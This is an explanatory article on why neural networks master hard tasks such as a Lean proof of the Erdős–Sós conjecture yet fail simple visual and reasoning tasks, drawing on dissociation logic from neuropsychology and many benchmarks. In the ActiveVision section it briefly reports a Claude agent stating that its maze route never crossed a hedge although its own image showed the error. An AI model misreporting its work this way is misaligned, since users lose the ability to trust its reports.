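# Why neural networks can master hard tasks and fail simpler ones, and what this shows about their learned representations

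## What does it mean for a network to master a hard task and fail a simpler one?

Artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind chatbots and image recognition, often do well on tasks that people find hard and fail tasks that people find easy. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox or jaggedness, among other names. It matters in practice because people constantly predict one ability from another. A teacher who has watched a student prove a geometry theorem doesn't then check whether the student can tell which of two lines is longer, but that check may be worth making with a network.

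In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, both mastered a hard task and failed a simpler one. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, reported that a pre-release version had proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In outline, if the points of a graph have more than k − 1 links each on average, the graph contains every tree (a branching shape without loops) that has k links. The proof took the model 20 hours and cost 363 dollars. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), a paper on the same conjecture, was in final proofreading when the news came, and now has an extra section that adapts the model's counting argument to a more general statement. *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), an illustrated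 exposition of the proof, already cites several follow-up papers by mathematicians.

GPT-6 Astra failed a simpler task when shown a photograph of a shop with a "WAL-MART" sign and a stop sign nearby. Asked whether the letter "T" would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down, the model said yes, wrongly claiming that the two were vertically aligned. In another picture, it picked out a white-haired man as close enough to touch a light pole, although everyone with white hair stood too far away. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors, which come from a test on which people scored 93.1% and the model 53.6%. The test included only questions whose answers independent reviewers unanimously agreed on.

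The two halves of this contrast are judged by different standards, though. The proof came in one of three attempts, and over many attempts the model settled only 5 of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom had set. One success is enough for a theorem, because Lean confirms the proof and the failed attempts cost only money. Nobody runs a checker on an everyday question, so a model that gets it wrong one time in three is unreliable at it. Google built a separate test around this concern, and *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes its aim as measuring whether models solve elementary tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra also does well on some visual tasks, and *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) puts it at human level on tests of two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The contrast is real, but it covers only some theorems and some visual tasks.

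### What a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the examples are mostly stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which, according to The Indian Express, a model works through thousands of mathematics problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer.

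Training adjusts a network's weights to produce good outputs on the examples. It doesn't specify a method for producing them, and very different weights can work equally well.

Each layer of a network encodes the input as a pattern of activity, called a representation, and passes it to later layers. A representation of the shop photograph might hold the identity of every letter, the colour of the stop sign and the horizontal position of both, or only some of these. The network gives the same wrong answer about the "T" whether an early layer loses the positions, so that no later layer can recover them, or the positions survive but later layers don't use them.

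Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A network trained on sums of three-digit numbers generalises in a modest sense if it can add three-digit pairs it has not seen, and in a stronger sense if it can add seven-digit numbers, which come from a different distribution. Success with the longer numbers is much better evidence that the network learned addition rather than a procedure that gives correct sums only within the training range.

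### Dissociations in brains and in networks

Neuropsychologists have long studied uneven abilities in patients with brain injuries. They call it a dissociation when one ability is intact while another, expected to go with it, is impaired. In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray proposed a strict test for a classical dissociation: the patient shows a deficit on one task, performs normally on another, and the difference between the two scores is statistically significant. Without the last condition, a patient who scored just below the cut-off on one task and just above it on the other would count as having a dissociation. A famous example of a dissociation is the patient H.M., whose surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampus to treat epilepsy. *Appendix H* of Andy's Brain Book recounts that he could still recall events from before the operation but could not form new memories of events.

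A single dissociation of this kind may show only that one task is more vulnerable to damage than the other, as the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out in 1955. *Double Dissociation*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher Davies, illustrates this with Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. This difference can be explained without supposing that rats have a separate system for each maze. Teuber therefore asked for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task II and passes task I while another patient, with damage elsewhere, does the reverse. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area leaves speech halting, while damage to Wernicke's area leaves speech fluent but impairs comprehension.

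Davies treats the step from a double dissociation to separate systems as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. It relies on the assumptions that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, that damage can remove components but not create new ones, and that all healthy people share the same basic architecture, so that two patients count as two damaged copies of one design. In a 2003 commentary, *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater attacks the inference with an example from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Yet the same digestive system processes both foods, with only some late chemical detail differing between them.

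Lashley's rats lost the harder maze first, as a single scale of difficulty would predict. GPT-6 Astra managed the proof but misjudged the falling letter in the photograph, and a scale of difficulty shared by people and the model can't explain that. The model may still have its own scale, on which the photograph is harder than the proof. In that case, it failed the task that was harder for it, as the rats did. In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) proposed searching for such reversals, where people find one of two tasks harder to learn and machines find the other harder. Researchers only need to rank the two tasks for people and for machines, so they don't need a common unit of difficulty.

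The model and an ordinary adult should not be read as a double dissociation, even though the adult can place the "T" and cannot prove the conjecture. The two never shared an architecture, and the model has not lost the ability to place the "T", which it may never have had. Comparing two networks with different training is little better. Damaging a trained network comes closer to the clinical case. Bullinaria and Chater did this with small networks trained on two tasks, and examined what the resulting dissociations imply about inferring separate modules from a double dissociation.

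Dissociations can still rule out some explanations, and Chater grants that even a single one is a strong constraint when whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. A case from memory research closely resembles the puzzle about networks. One early model held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and more. H.M. fitted that model. Then, around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., a patient who could hold only an item or two in verbal short-term memory yet learned new material normally over the long term. The supposedly more demanding ability had survived the loss of the one it was thought to depend on, so there had to be another route into long-term memory. Similarly, if a network does a hard task but lacks an ability the task seems to require, it probably did not reach its answer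 through that ability, at least in the form that the simple test measures.

### Three senses of "simpler"

Whether a network has failed a simpler task depends on what "simpler" means. One task can be simpler than another in at least three ways: people may make fewer errors on it, children may learn it earlier, or the harder task may logically contain it. In the third case, a correct solution to the harder task gives the answer to the simpler one with almost no further work. For example, anyone who has sorted five numbers by size has already found the largest.

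Children don't always master early the tasks that adults rarely get wrong. On BabyVision, a set of basic visual puzzles published in January 2026, adults scored 94.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. But on a smaller version of the test, three-year-olds scored about 40% and six-year-olds about 65%. Despite the article's headline, much of the visual skill that adults take for granted in these puzzles takes many years to develop.

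A skill learned early is not necessarily part of a skill learned later, either. Bier and colleagues note that six-month-old infants can learn to distinguish cats from dogs. Children learn long division years later, but it doesn't require recognising animals. Nobody finds it paradoxical that a pocket calculator can divide correctly but cannot recognise animals.

The strangest mismatch is that people can fail a task even when another task they have mastered contains everything it requires. Anyone who can correctly state what makes a number even knows enough to classify 798, yet Bier and colleagues report that a large minority of people who can define odd and even still systematically call numbers like 798 odd. They explain that people's representation of a number includes its size, its appearance and many other features irrelevant to evenness. These features place 798 closer to the boundary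 between odd and even than a "more even" number such as 400, and sometimes on the wrong side of it.

A network's failure at a simpler task is strictly puzzling only if the harder task it has mastered contains the simpler one. How rarely people err on a task, or how early they learn it, depends on their bodies, their schooling, and the way their abilities develop together. The Erdős–Sós proof contains no step that requires judging where a letter would fall. A person who could write the proof could almost certainly judge that too, so in the everyday sense the proof presupposes this ability, but there is no contradiction in a machine having one ability without the other.

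A hard task often contains a simpler one only when it is done by a particular method. Long multiplication on paper includes single-digit addition, but looking up the product in a table does not, so a correct product demonstrates an ability to add only if the system used the paper method. The people who misjudge 798 show that someone can know a rule in one form and fail to apply it in another, so even a strict puzzle may have an ordinary explanation.

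### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests and at draughts, but that giving a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how much work is involved. Abstract thought evolved recently, and people do it slowly and with effort. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

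Moravec's account suggests that machines are better at reasoning and humans at perception, but that division has since blurred. In 2019 Bier and colleagues wrote that nobody used neural networks for arithmetic or logic, whose long chains of exact steps suit conventional circuits better. In 2026 a neural network proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, and *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* finds that all six leading models it covers are strong at recognition, counting and visual reading. The remaining weaknesses are harder to predict. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this "jagged intelligence" in 2024; The Indian Express quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well and others "fail catastrophically", and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, in whom many abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood,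 which is why the geometry teacher can skip the check.

### A number for jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure the unevenness. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the average human score μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below people. They then clip it at a limit *C*, for instance 3, so that one vastly superhuman result cannot swamp the rest:

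$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task, has an index of 0. Morris and colleagues apply the method to two Gemini models, using AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

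| Model | Test | Human mean | Human SD | Model score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

No score reaches the limit of 3, so clipping changes nothing. The standard deviation of two z-scores is half the distance between them, which is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.5, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, and it is smoother because it improved more on the grids than on the mathematics.

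The index measures only the spread between scores. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores were swapped, so that it did well on the grids and badly on the mathematics, *J* would still be 1.5. The index therefore does not show which task presupposes which. It also does not show whether a model has failed, since Gemini 3 Pro beats the human average on both tests and still scores 0.91. Clipping can also hide spread. At *C* = 3, a model ten standard deviations above the human average in one subject and three above it in another would be rated perfectly smooth.

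The choice of comparison group matters as much as the formula. Morris and colleagues compare the mathematics scores with those of experts, but the grid scores with those of the general population. Using ordinary adults for the mathematics comparison too would probably raise the mathematics z-scores, and therefore the index. They offer the figures as an illustration of the method, and two tests are far too few to profile either model.

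## Which simple visual tasks do models fail?

Clinical tests of vision provide the same kind of comparison group for every task, which the jaggedness example lacked. Neuropsychologists use them to identify which part of a patient's sight an injury has impaired, by comparing the patient's score with those of healthy adults who took the same test. In late 2024, researchers in New Zealand gave a large set of these tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These were leading vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

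The set held 51 tests, 29 from clinical batteries and 22 from a toolbox of classic experiments on perception. Published norms covered 24 tests, and 60 online volunteers supplied norms for the rest. Clinicians count a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy mean as a deficit. By that rule, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with a known standard deviation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. Each model scored more than two standard deviations above the mean on only one or two tests.

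In one test, the model sees two circles, each with a small gap in its outline, and has to say whether the gaps are in the same position. In another, it has to say whether two straight lines, one above the other, are parallel. In a third, it has to name three overlapping capital letters and, as a control, letters that stand side by side. The models did as well as people on the control, so they could recognize the letters, but they did considerably worse when the letters overlapped.

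Vision scientists sort such tasks by stage. Low-level vision detects lengths, sizes, orientations and positions. Mid-level vision groups these into shapes and works out which are in front, and high-level vision recognises and names the result. The three models did slightly better than people on the high-level tests and much worse on the others. On a scale where zero means human accuracy, their average was 0.39 lower for low-level tests than for high-level ones, and 0.32 lower for mid-level tests. Both differences are statistically significant, as a classical dissociation requires, but they are between groups of tests rather than between two single tasks. The models' scores across the 51 tests correlated with one another at above 0.79, so the pattern was not specific to one company's model.

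Some of these deficits are weaker evidence of impairment than the clinical term "deficit" suggests. All three models scored below chance on a test that shows a square partly covering a circle, or the reverse. The model must say whether this picture looks more like one in which the covered shape is whole or one in which that shape has a piece cut out. People choose the whole shape because they see it as continuing behind the other. A model that chooses the cut shape has gone by what is literally visible. Its answer is marked wrong because it differs from the human one, but it is not a factual error. The models also scored below chance on a test of hidden contours, but that test has only five questions, so each mistake lowers the score by 20 points.

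The two-standard-deviation rule is also strict on tasks where people rarely make mistakes. If healthy adults average 98% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a model that scores 94% has a "deficit". The question format also differed between stages. Naming tasks, which these models do best, appeared mostly at the high level. The tests of gaps, lines and circle sizes are the most convincing. Each has 30 or 40 questions with answers that anyone can check with a ruler, and the researchers drew new images for them, so the images could not have been in the models' training data.

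Even those tests do not produce a strict paradox. To recognise a stapler, a network must respond to its edges in some way, but it need not report whether two of them are equally long. The pattern probably comes from the training data. These models learn largely from web images paired with text, and captions identify objects such as staplers but seldom mention the length of a line.

### Abilities that children develop early

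Developmental psychologists order abilities by the age at which children acquire them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used this order in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* to test whether models fail easy tasks because they lack core knowledge, the basic abilities that appear early in childhood, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities. They assigned these abilities to the stages of development described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, and ran the benchmark on 230 models with 11 prompts each.

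Object permanence belongs to the earliest stage, from birth to about two. A typical question shows a video of someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model must say where the ball is. Perspective-taking, which comes later in childhood, means working out what someone standing elsewhere would see. Understanding intentions and using tools belong to the last stage, which begins at around 11. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and four of the models; o1 and QVQ-72B are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

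| | Object permanence | Perspective-taking | Understanding intentions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 43.1 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.4 | 34.2 | 73.0 | 98.0 |
| o1 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 87.5 | 98.2 |
| QVQ-72B | 53.2 | 83.3 | 30.7 | 94.8 |

All four models beat people at tool use and fall far short of them on object permanence. In people, according to Li and colleagues, understanding what others intend depends largely on understanding what they see. But in the middle columns, GPT-4o scores higher than people on intentions and less than half as high as they do on perspective. GPT-4o must therefore have another route to the right answers about intentions, as with K.F.'s long-term memory.

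QVQ-72B does the reverse, with good results on perspective-taking and very poor results on intentions, and InternVL3-78B, another open model, has a similar profile. On average, models do well on late abilities and badly on early ones, but something in how developers build or train a particular model can reverse this pattern.

The questions are also harder than the labels suggest. Li and colleagues made them more difficult than the tests psychologists give to children, because the models have much more knowledge than a child. People got only 75.6% right on spatiality, an ability the framework places in infancy, and 71.9% on hierarchical relations, such as the fact that all roses are flowers but not all flowers are roses. A model that loses track of a ball among shuffled cups may still represent the ball as existing while it is hidden.

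The scoring can also make abilities tested with more options look stronger. Li and colleagues divide accuracy by the score that guessing would give, so that they can compare questions with different numbers of options. A perfect score then becomes 1 / 0.5 = 2 on true-or-false questions and 1 / 0.25 = 4 on questions with four options. However, the raw percentages also rise from early to late abilities, so this flaw does not explain the main finding.

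### Do early abilities support later ones in models?

Li and colleagues then tested whether models that are good at one ability tend to be good at others. Several of the late abilities correlate strongly with each other. Object permanence, spatiality and continuity (knowing that an object stays in one piece as it moves) correlate only weakly with most of the later abilities, as do perspective-taking, intuitive physics and conservation (knowing that water keeps its volume when poured into a different glass). Many of the correlations are below 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models, unlike children, do not build later abilities on early ones.

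They also fitted a straight line to each ability's scores against model size. The line rises significantly less steeply for seven of the nine early and middle abilities than for late abilities. For perspective-taking, it falls, so larger models tend to do worse.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the claim that early and late abilities are separate. Li and colleagues compared models' CoreCognition scores with their scores on 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from the SEED-Bench test. Apart from perspective-taking and intuitive physics, the core abilities strongly predicted most of these scores. Li and colleagues present this as support for the view that core knowledge is essential to higher-level reasoning. But if models can do the hard tasks without the early abilities, those abilities are not essential to the tasks, at least for models.

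The two findings can both be true if some models are better than others at most things. Pupils at good schools tend to do well in both French and chemistry, though nobody needs French to do chemistry. Similarly, a better-trained model may score higher on both object permanence tests and a public benchmark without using object permanence to solve the benchmark. A strong correlation across models therefore can't show that one ability supports another.

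Weak correlations are not decisive either. On tool use, all eight proprietary models in the paper's main comparison score between 95% and 100%, a range too narrow to reveal much correlation with anything. When Li and colleagues added weaker models to the analysis, the correlations rose slightly, which they attributed to weak models doing badly on everything. Each model's scores in the table are better evidence than the correlations, since GPT-4o's results show directly that one score can be high while the other is low. Those results don't show how GPT-4o gets its right answers. To investigate that, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment, Concept Hacking, in which they altered images so that the correct answer flipped.

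### Tests with children as the comparison

CoreCognition took its order of abilities from research on children but did not compare models with children. Two benchmarks from January 2026 made that comparison. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 visual puzzles of 22 types, starting from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

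Performance varied greatly with the type of puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved 83.3% of the "lines observation" puzzles, on which several other models scored zero, but only 13.2% of those that involve following a line from one object to another. In one of these, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini switched to the wrong line where two crossed, so it matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. No model scored above 20.5% on counting the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack with some blocks hidden. Models did better on puzzles with a rule that words can express, such as a pattern that rotates by a fixed amount each time.

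The comparison with children is much smaller than the benchmark. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children in each of four age groups, all from one school, in a single 45-minute lesson. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that scored consistently above the three-year-olds, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or about four of the 20 puzzles.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has ten tasks with 50 questions each, including reading clocks, finding the numbers 1 to 16 in a scrambled grid and following a path through a maze. GPT-5 scored 67.3 out of 100, while children aged six and seven scored 95.3. The children's score comes from only three children, and it is far above the roughly 65% that six-year-olds scored on Baby Vision's puzzles, so how well young children do depends heavily on the choice of questions. Models do badly on the same kinds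 of task in both benchmarks. Of the six visual abilities KidVis measures, GPT-5 was weakest at tracking, where it scored 48.0, compared with 82.0 for visual memory.

The studies agree less about whether larger models see better. In KidVis, the Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters (weights) scored 34.3, 38.6 and 36.3, which fits the flat slopes in CoreCognition. Chen and colleagues tested models from the same family and found that scores rose slowly and unevenly with size: 14.6% at 4 billion parameters, 13.1% at 8 billion, 17.4% at 32 billion and 22.2% at 235 billion. Their largest model is well beyond the range that KidVis covered.

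### Following ropes and counting loops

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark that isolates the tasks that had given models the most trouble. Its programs generate 17 kinds of visual problem, such as counting tangled closed loops, tracing a maze, or comparing two panels of shapes for differences. An image generator then redraws each diagram as a realistic photograph, so the loops become ropes on driftwood and the maze becomes a garden with hedges. The program that drew the diagram also supplies the correct answer.

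GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 10.6%, and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. Their success suggests that the image generator had not made the answers wrong by adding or leaving out a rope.

These percentages rest on only 85 questions, five for each task. GPT-5.5 answered nine correctly, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but the gap between them and the human participants is far too large to be chance. All the models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, which matches people on other tests of two-dimensional spatial reasoning.

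Zhang and colleagues gave no credit for answers that were nearly right, so a model that counted 11 regions out of 12 scored the same as one that counted three. For the counting tasks, this probably understates how well the models perceive the pictures, since they usually undercounted, and by a larger share as the picture grew more crowded. More lenient scoring would hardly raise the tracing results, because on the tasks that require a list of what lies along a route, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none completed a route in 18 runs of the benchmark. On two of the comparison tasks, models in several runs reported no differences for nearly every pair of panels.

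Zhang and colleagues also tested agents, systems in which a model can write and run image-processing code and look at the results. Accuracy rose to 24.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 37.6% with GPT-5.5 and 50.6% with Claude Fable 5. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question. They improved most at comparing shapes, where a program can crop two regions and measure them, but none ever counted the tangled loops correctly.

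### Do models fail because they look only once?

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to a difference in how people and models look at things. A person tracing a rope moves their gaze along it, stops at a confusing crossing and goes back if necessary. Each guess about the rope's path determines where they look next. A vision-language model normally processes the picture only once. A separate network, the image encoder, typically divides the picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a visual token. The language model receives these tokens with the question and uses the same tokens until it answers.

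If this is the cause, models should do worst on tasks where no single summary of the picture contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to be like this. Twenty randomly scattered dots have 190 pairwise spatial relations, too many for a short description.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the single encoding does not settle the matter, because a model can look again at the encoder's output by shifting its attention among the visual tokens as it writes out its reasoning. The results suggest that models don't make good use of this ability. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%, the same as when it wasn't shown the pictures. Its highest reasoning setting raised the score by eight percentage points but cost nearly a hundred times as much per question.

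However, models could also undercount and lose routes because the encoder blurs neighbouring ropes together. If so, paying more attention to the encoder's tokens won't separate the ropes. The model would need to zoom in and encode that part of the picture again.

The agents could do that. The one based on GPT-5.5 inspected images 18 times per question on average and still got most questions wrong. Some of the other agents' errors show why. One Claude agent wrote code to find a path through the hedge maze, and the code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent then looked at a picture of its marked route, in which the mistake was visible, and stated that the route never crossed a hedge.

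Results on scientific images support the same conclusion, although those images are far from simple. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks with inspection tools available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

The one-look explanation fits the models' failures with long ropes and crowded scenes much better than their failures on the clinical tests. People don't need to scan a picture back and forth to see whether two lines are parallel, yet the models of 2024 had trouble with such judgements too.

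Wang and colleagues suggest instead that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines. Chen and colleagues argue that the model reasons about shapes by turning them into words, which lose the exact curve of an edge. They also adapted 280 of their puzzles for image generators, which answer by drawing on the picture. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should help most with tracing. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of the puzzles but none of the mazes or the puzzles about connecting lines. This result doesn't support Chen and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because image generators may have weaknesses of their own. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to find out whether the encoder loses the information or the language model fails to use it.

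### What a picture implies

Guo and colleagues designed Humanity's Sixth Sense, the October 2026 test that included the falling letter "T", around questions that people answer quickly and intuitively about things a scene implies but does not show. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Reviewers removed any question that a sharp close-up of the right spot would answer, so seeing more detail should not be enough on its own. Of 3,466 draft questions, 522 remained, 288 about images and 234 about short videos.

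GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% was the best score of the 25 models. It scored 6.6% without the images and videos, so it could not have guessed most of its correct answers from the wording. Questions about people's motives and roles were the hardest category for 21 of the 25 models. Guo and colleagues examined 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as a size or the direction someone faces, 41% to a wrong inference about something out of view, and only 5% to faulty logic. Most of the errors were therefore in the premises, which would explain why a model that can prove a theorem gains so little here from its skill at reasoning.

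The leading score has barely moved since. Gemini 4 Argon now leads Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4%, but it may be no better than GPT-6 Astra, because both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points.

An answer is correct only if it meets every criterion the question's author wrote, as judged by another model, Claude Opus 5. The 522 questions have only 723 criteria in total, so most have just one, which makes the rule less strict than it sounds. The official answers are more open to dispute. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents six of the questions with replies from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. For a photograph of a striped flag, the official answer is that the wind blows toward the camera, but all three models said it blows from right to left. For a painting of a traveller with two dogs, the official answer is that he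 entered from the bottom edge of the frame, but the models said he entered from the lower-left side. A reasonable person could agree with the models about the traveller.

Guo and colleagues work mainly at Scale AI and at Elorian, a visual AI start-up from a former Google DeepMind researcher. Elorian also has an interest in the result, because it benefits when existing models appear weak at visual tasks. Its announcement says that most current models lack fundamental visual skills.

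Neither concern is big enough to explain the gap. Twenty people answered in their own words, as the models did, and agreed with the official answers 93.1% of the time. Even on the questions where they felt unsure, they scored 85.7%. To close a gap of almost 40 points, about 200 of the 522 official answers would have to be wrong even though people accept them. The participants were annotators, like the people who wrote the questions, and may share some of their assumptions, but hardly enough to produce 200 such errors.

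The best models now rarely fail on more elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google's reliability test, covers 544 text and image prompts chosen because they are simple and a failure on them would be surprising. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. ActiveVision's tasks are also easy for people, but its designers chose them because they should need more than one look. This difference explains much of why leading models score near 100% on one benchmark and near 10% on the other.

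The errors that remain on Google's test are mostly visual. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and checked whether models succeeded consistently across variants and repeated tries. The top five models did so for 85.8% of the families on average. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. In one prompt, models from several companies miscount the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them; the correct answer is four.

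## Which simple language and reasoning tasks do models fail?

Plain-text questions rule out the possibility that an image encoder lost the answer. They also allow a stricter test than photographs do, because a researcher can write a hard question that contains an easy one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built ConsisEval, a benchmark of such pairs. In one easy question, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the model must work out the number of bedrooms. In the hard version, each bedroom also has two windows, and the model must work out the number of windows. The usual way to reach the answer of 12 windows includes finding that there are six bedrooms.

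Yang and colleagues took 732 easy questions from public tests of school mathematics, programming and instruction-following. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it where necessary. Each hard question had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, and more. A model that solves the hard question but fails the easy one therefore seems to have mastered a task that contains the one it fails.

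The consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one. If *P(a)* is its chance of solving an easy question in one attempt and *P(b)* its chance of solving the hard partner, then over all pairs *i*:

$$CS = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score (92.2%) and Baichuan2-7B the lowest (51.0%). Much stronger models have since replaced both, but the results still help clarify what counts as a dissociation.

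### Slips and gaps

Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly and its errors are random, equally likely on every question. If each easy question is paired with a harder one, then among a thousand pairs where the model solves the hard question, it will fail the easy one in about fifty. These failures don't show that the model lacks an ability, because it would probably get each question right on a second try.

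The ConsisEval results look much like this. The table gives the percentage of easy questions that four of the models failed, first overall and then only where the model solved the paired hard question.

| Model | Maths, overall | Maths, after hard partner | Code, overall | Code, after hard partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.8 | 3.2 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.5 | 3.4 | 18.9 | 14.5 |
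| Llama 2 70B | 29.5 | 16.3 | 65.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.7 | 42.1 | 85.1 | 36.9 |

Yang and colleagues tested models on pairs of easy and hard questions, and none of the models did worse on the easy questions after solving the hard ones. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus failed easy questions almost exactly as often after solving the hard partner as they did overall, which is what we would expect if their errors were independent. The weaker models failed easy questions far less often after solving the hard partner, probably because some pairs are easier than others and weak models get those pairs right.

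An average can still hide gaps on particular questions. A model that fails every question 5% of the time can have the same consistency score as a model that always fails the same five questions in a hundred. Only asking each question repeatedly can distinguish them, because a model with a 5% failure rate would fail a given question five times in a row only about once in three million. Yang and colleagues sampled repeatedly and found questions that GPT-4 solved less often than the harder questions they were paired with. On one of these, it reached the right answer, then made it wrong by adding a step prompted by information it didn't need. But for models with a fee per answer, they stopped sampling after the first correct answer, so their estimates for single questions are rough.

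Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues tried three versions of this measure. In the squared-error version, a model that picks one particular wrong option with probability *p* and is otherwise right has an error of 2*p*. Of this, 2*p*² is squared bias and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Two models that are both right 95% of the time can therefore have very different scores, 0.95 if the model gets every question wrong 5% of the time and 0 if it always fails the same five questions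 in a hundred.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They counted a question as easy if the largest model reasoned only briefly about it, so the easy questions weren't necessarily easy for people. On the easiest questions, larger models made fewer errors, and a greater share of those errors were systematic. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that were random stayed level or rose with model size. Taking a vote among several answers removes random errors but not systematic ones, so it should help less with the errors that large models still make on easy questions.

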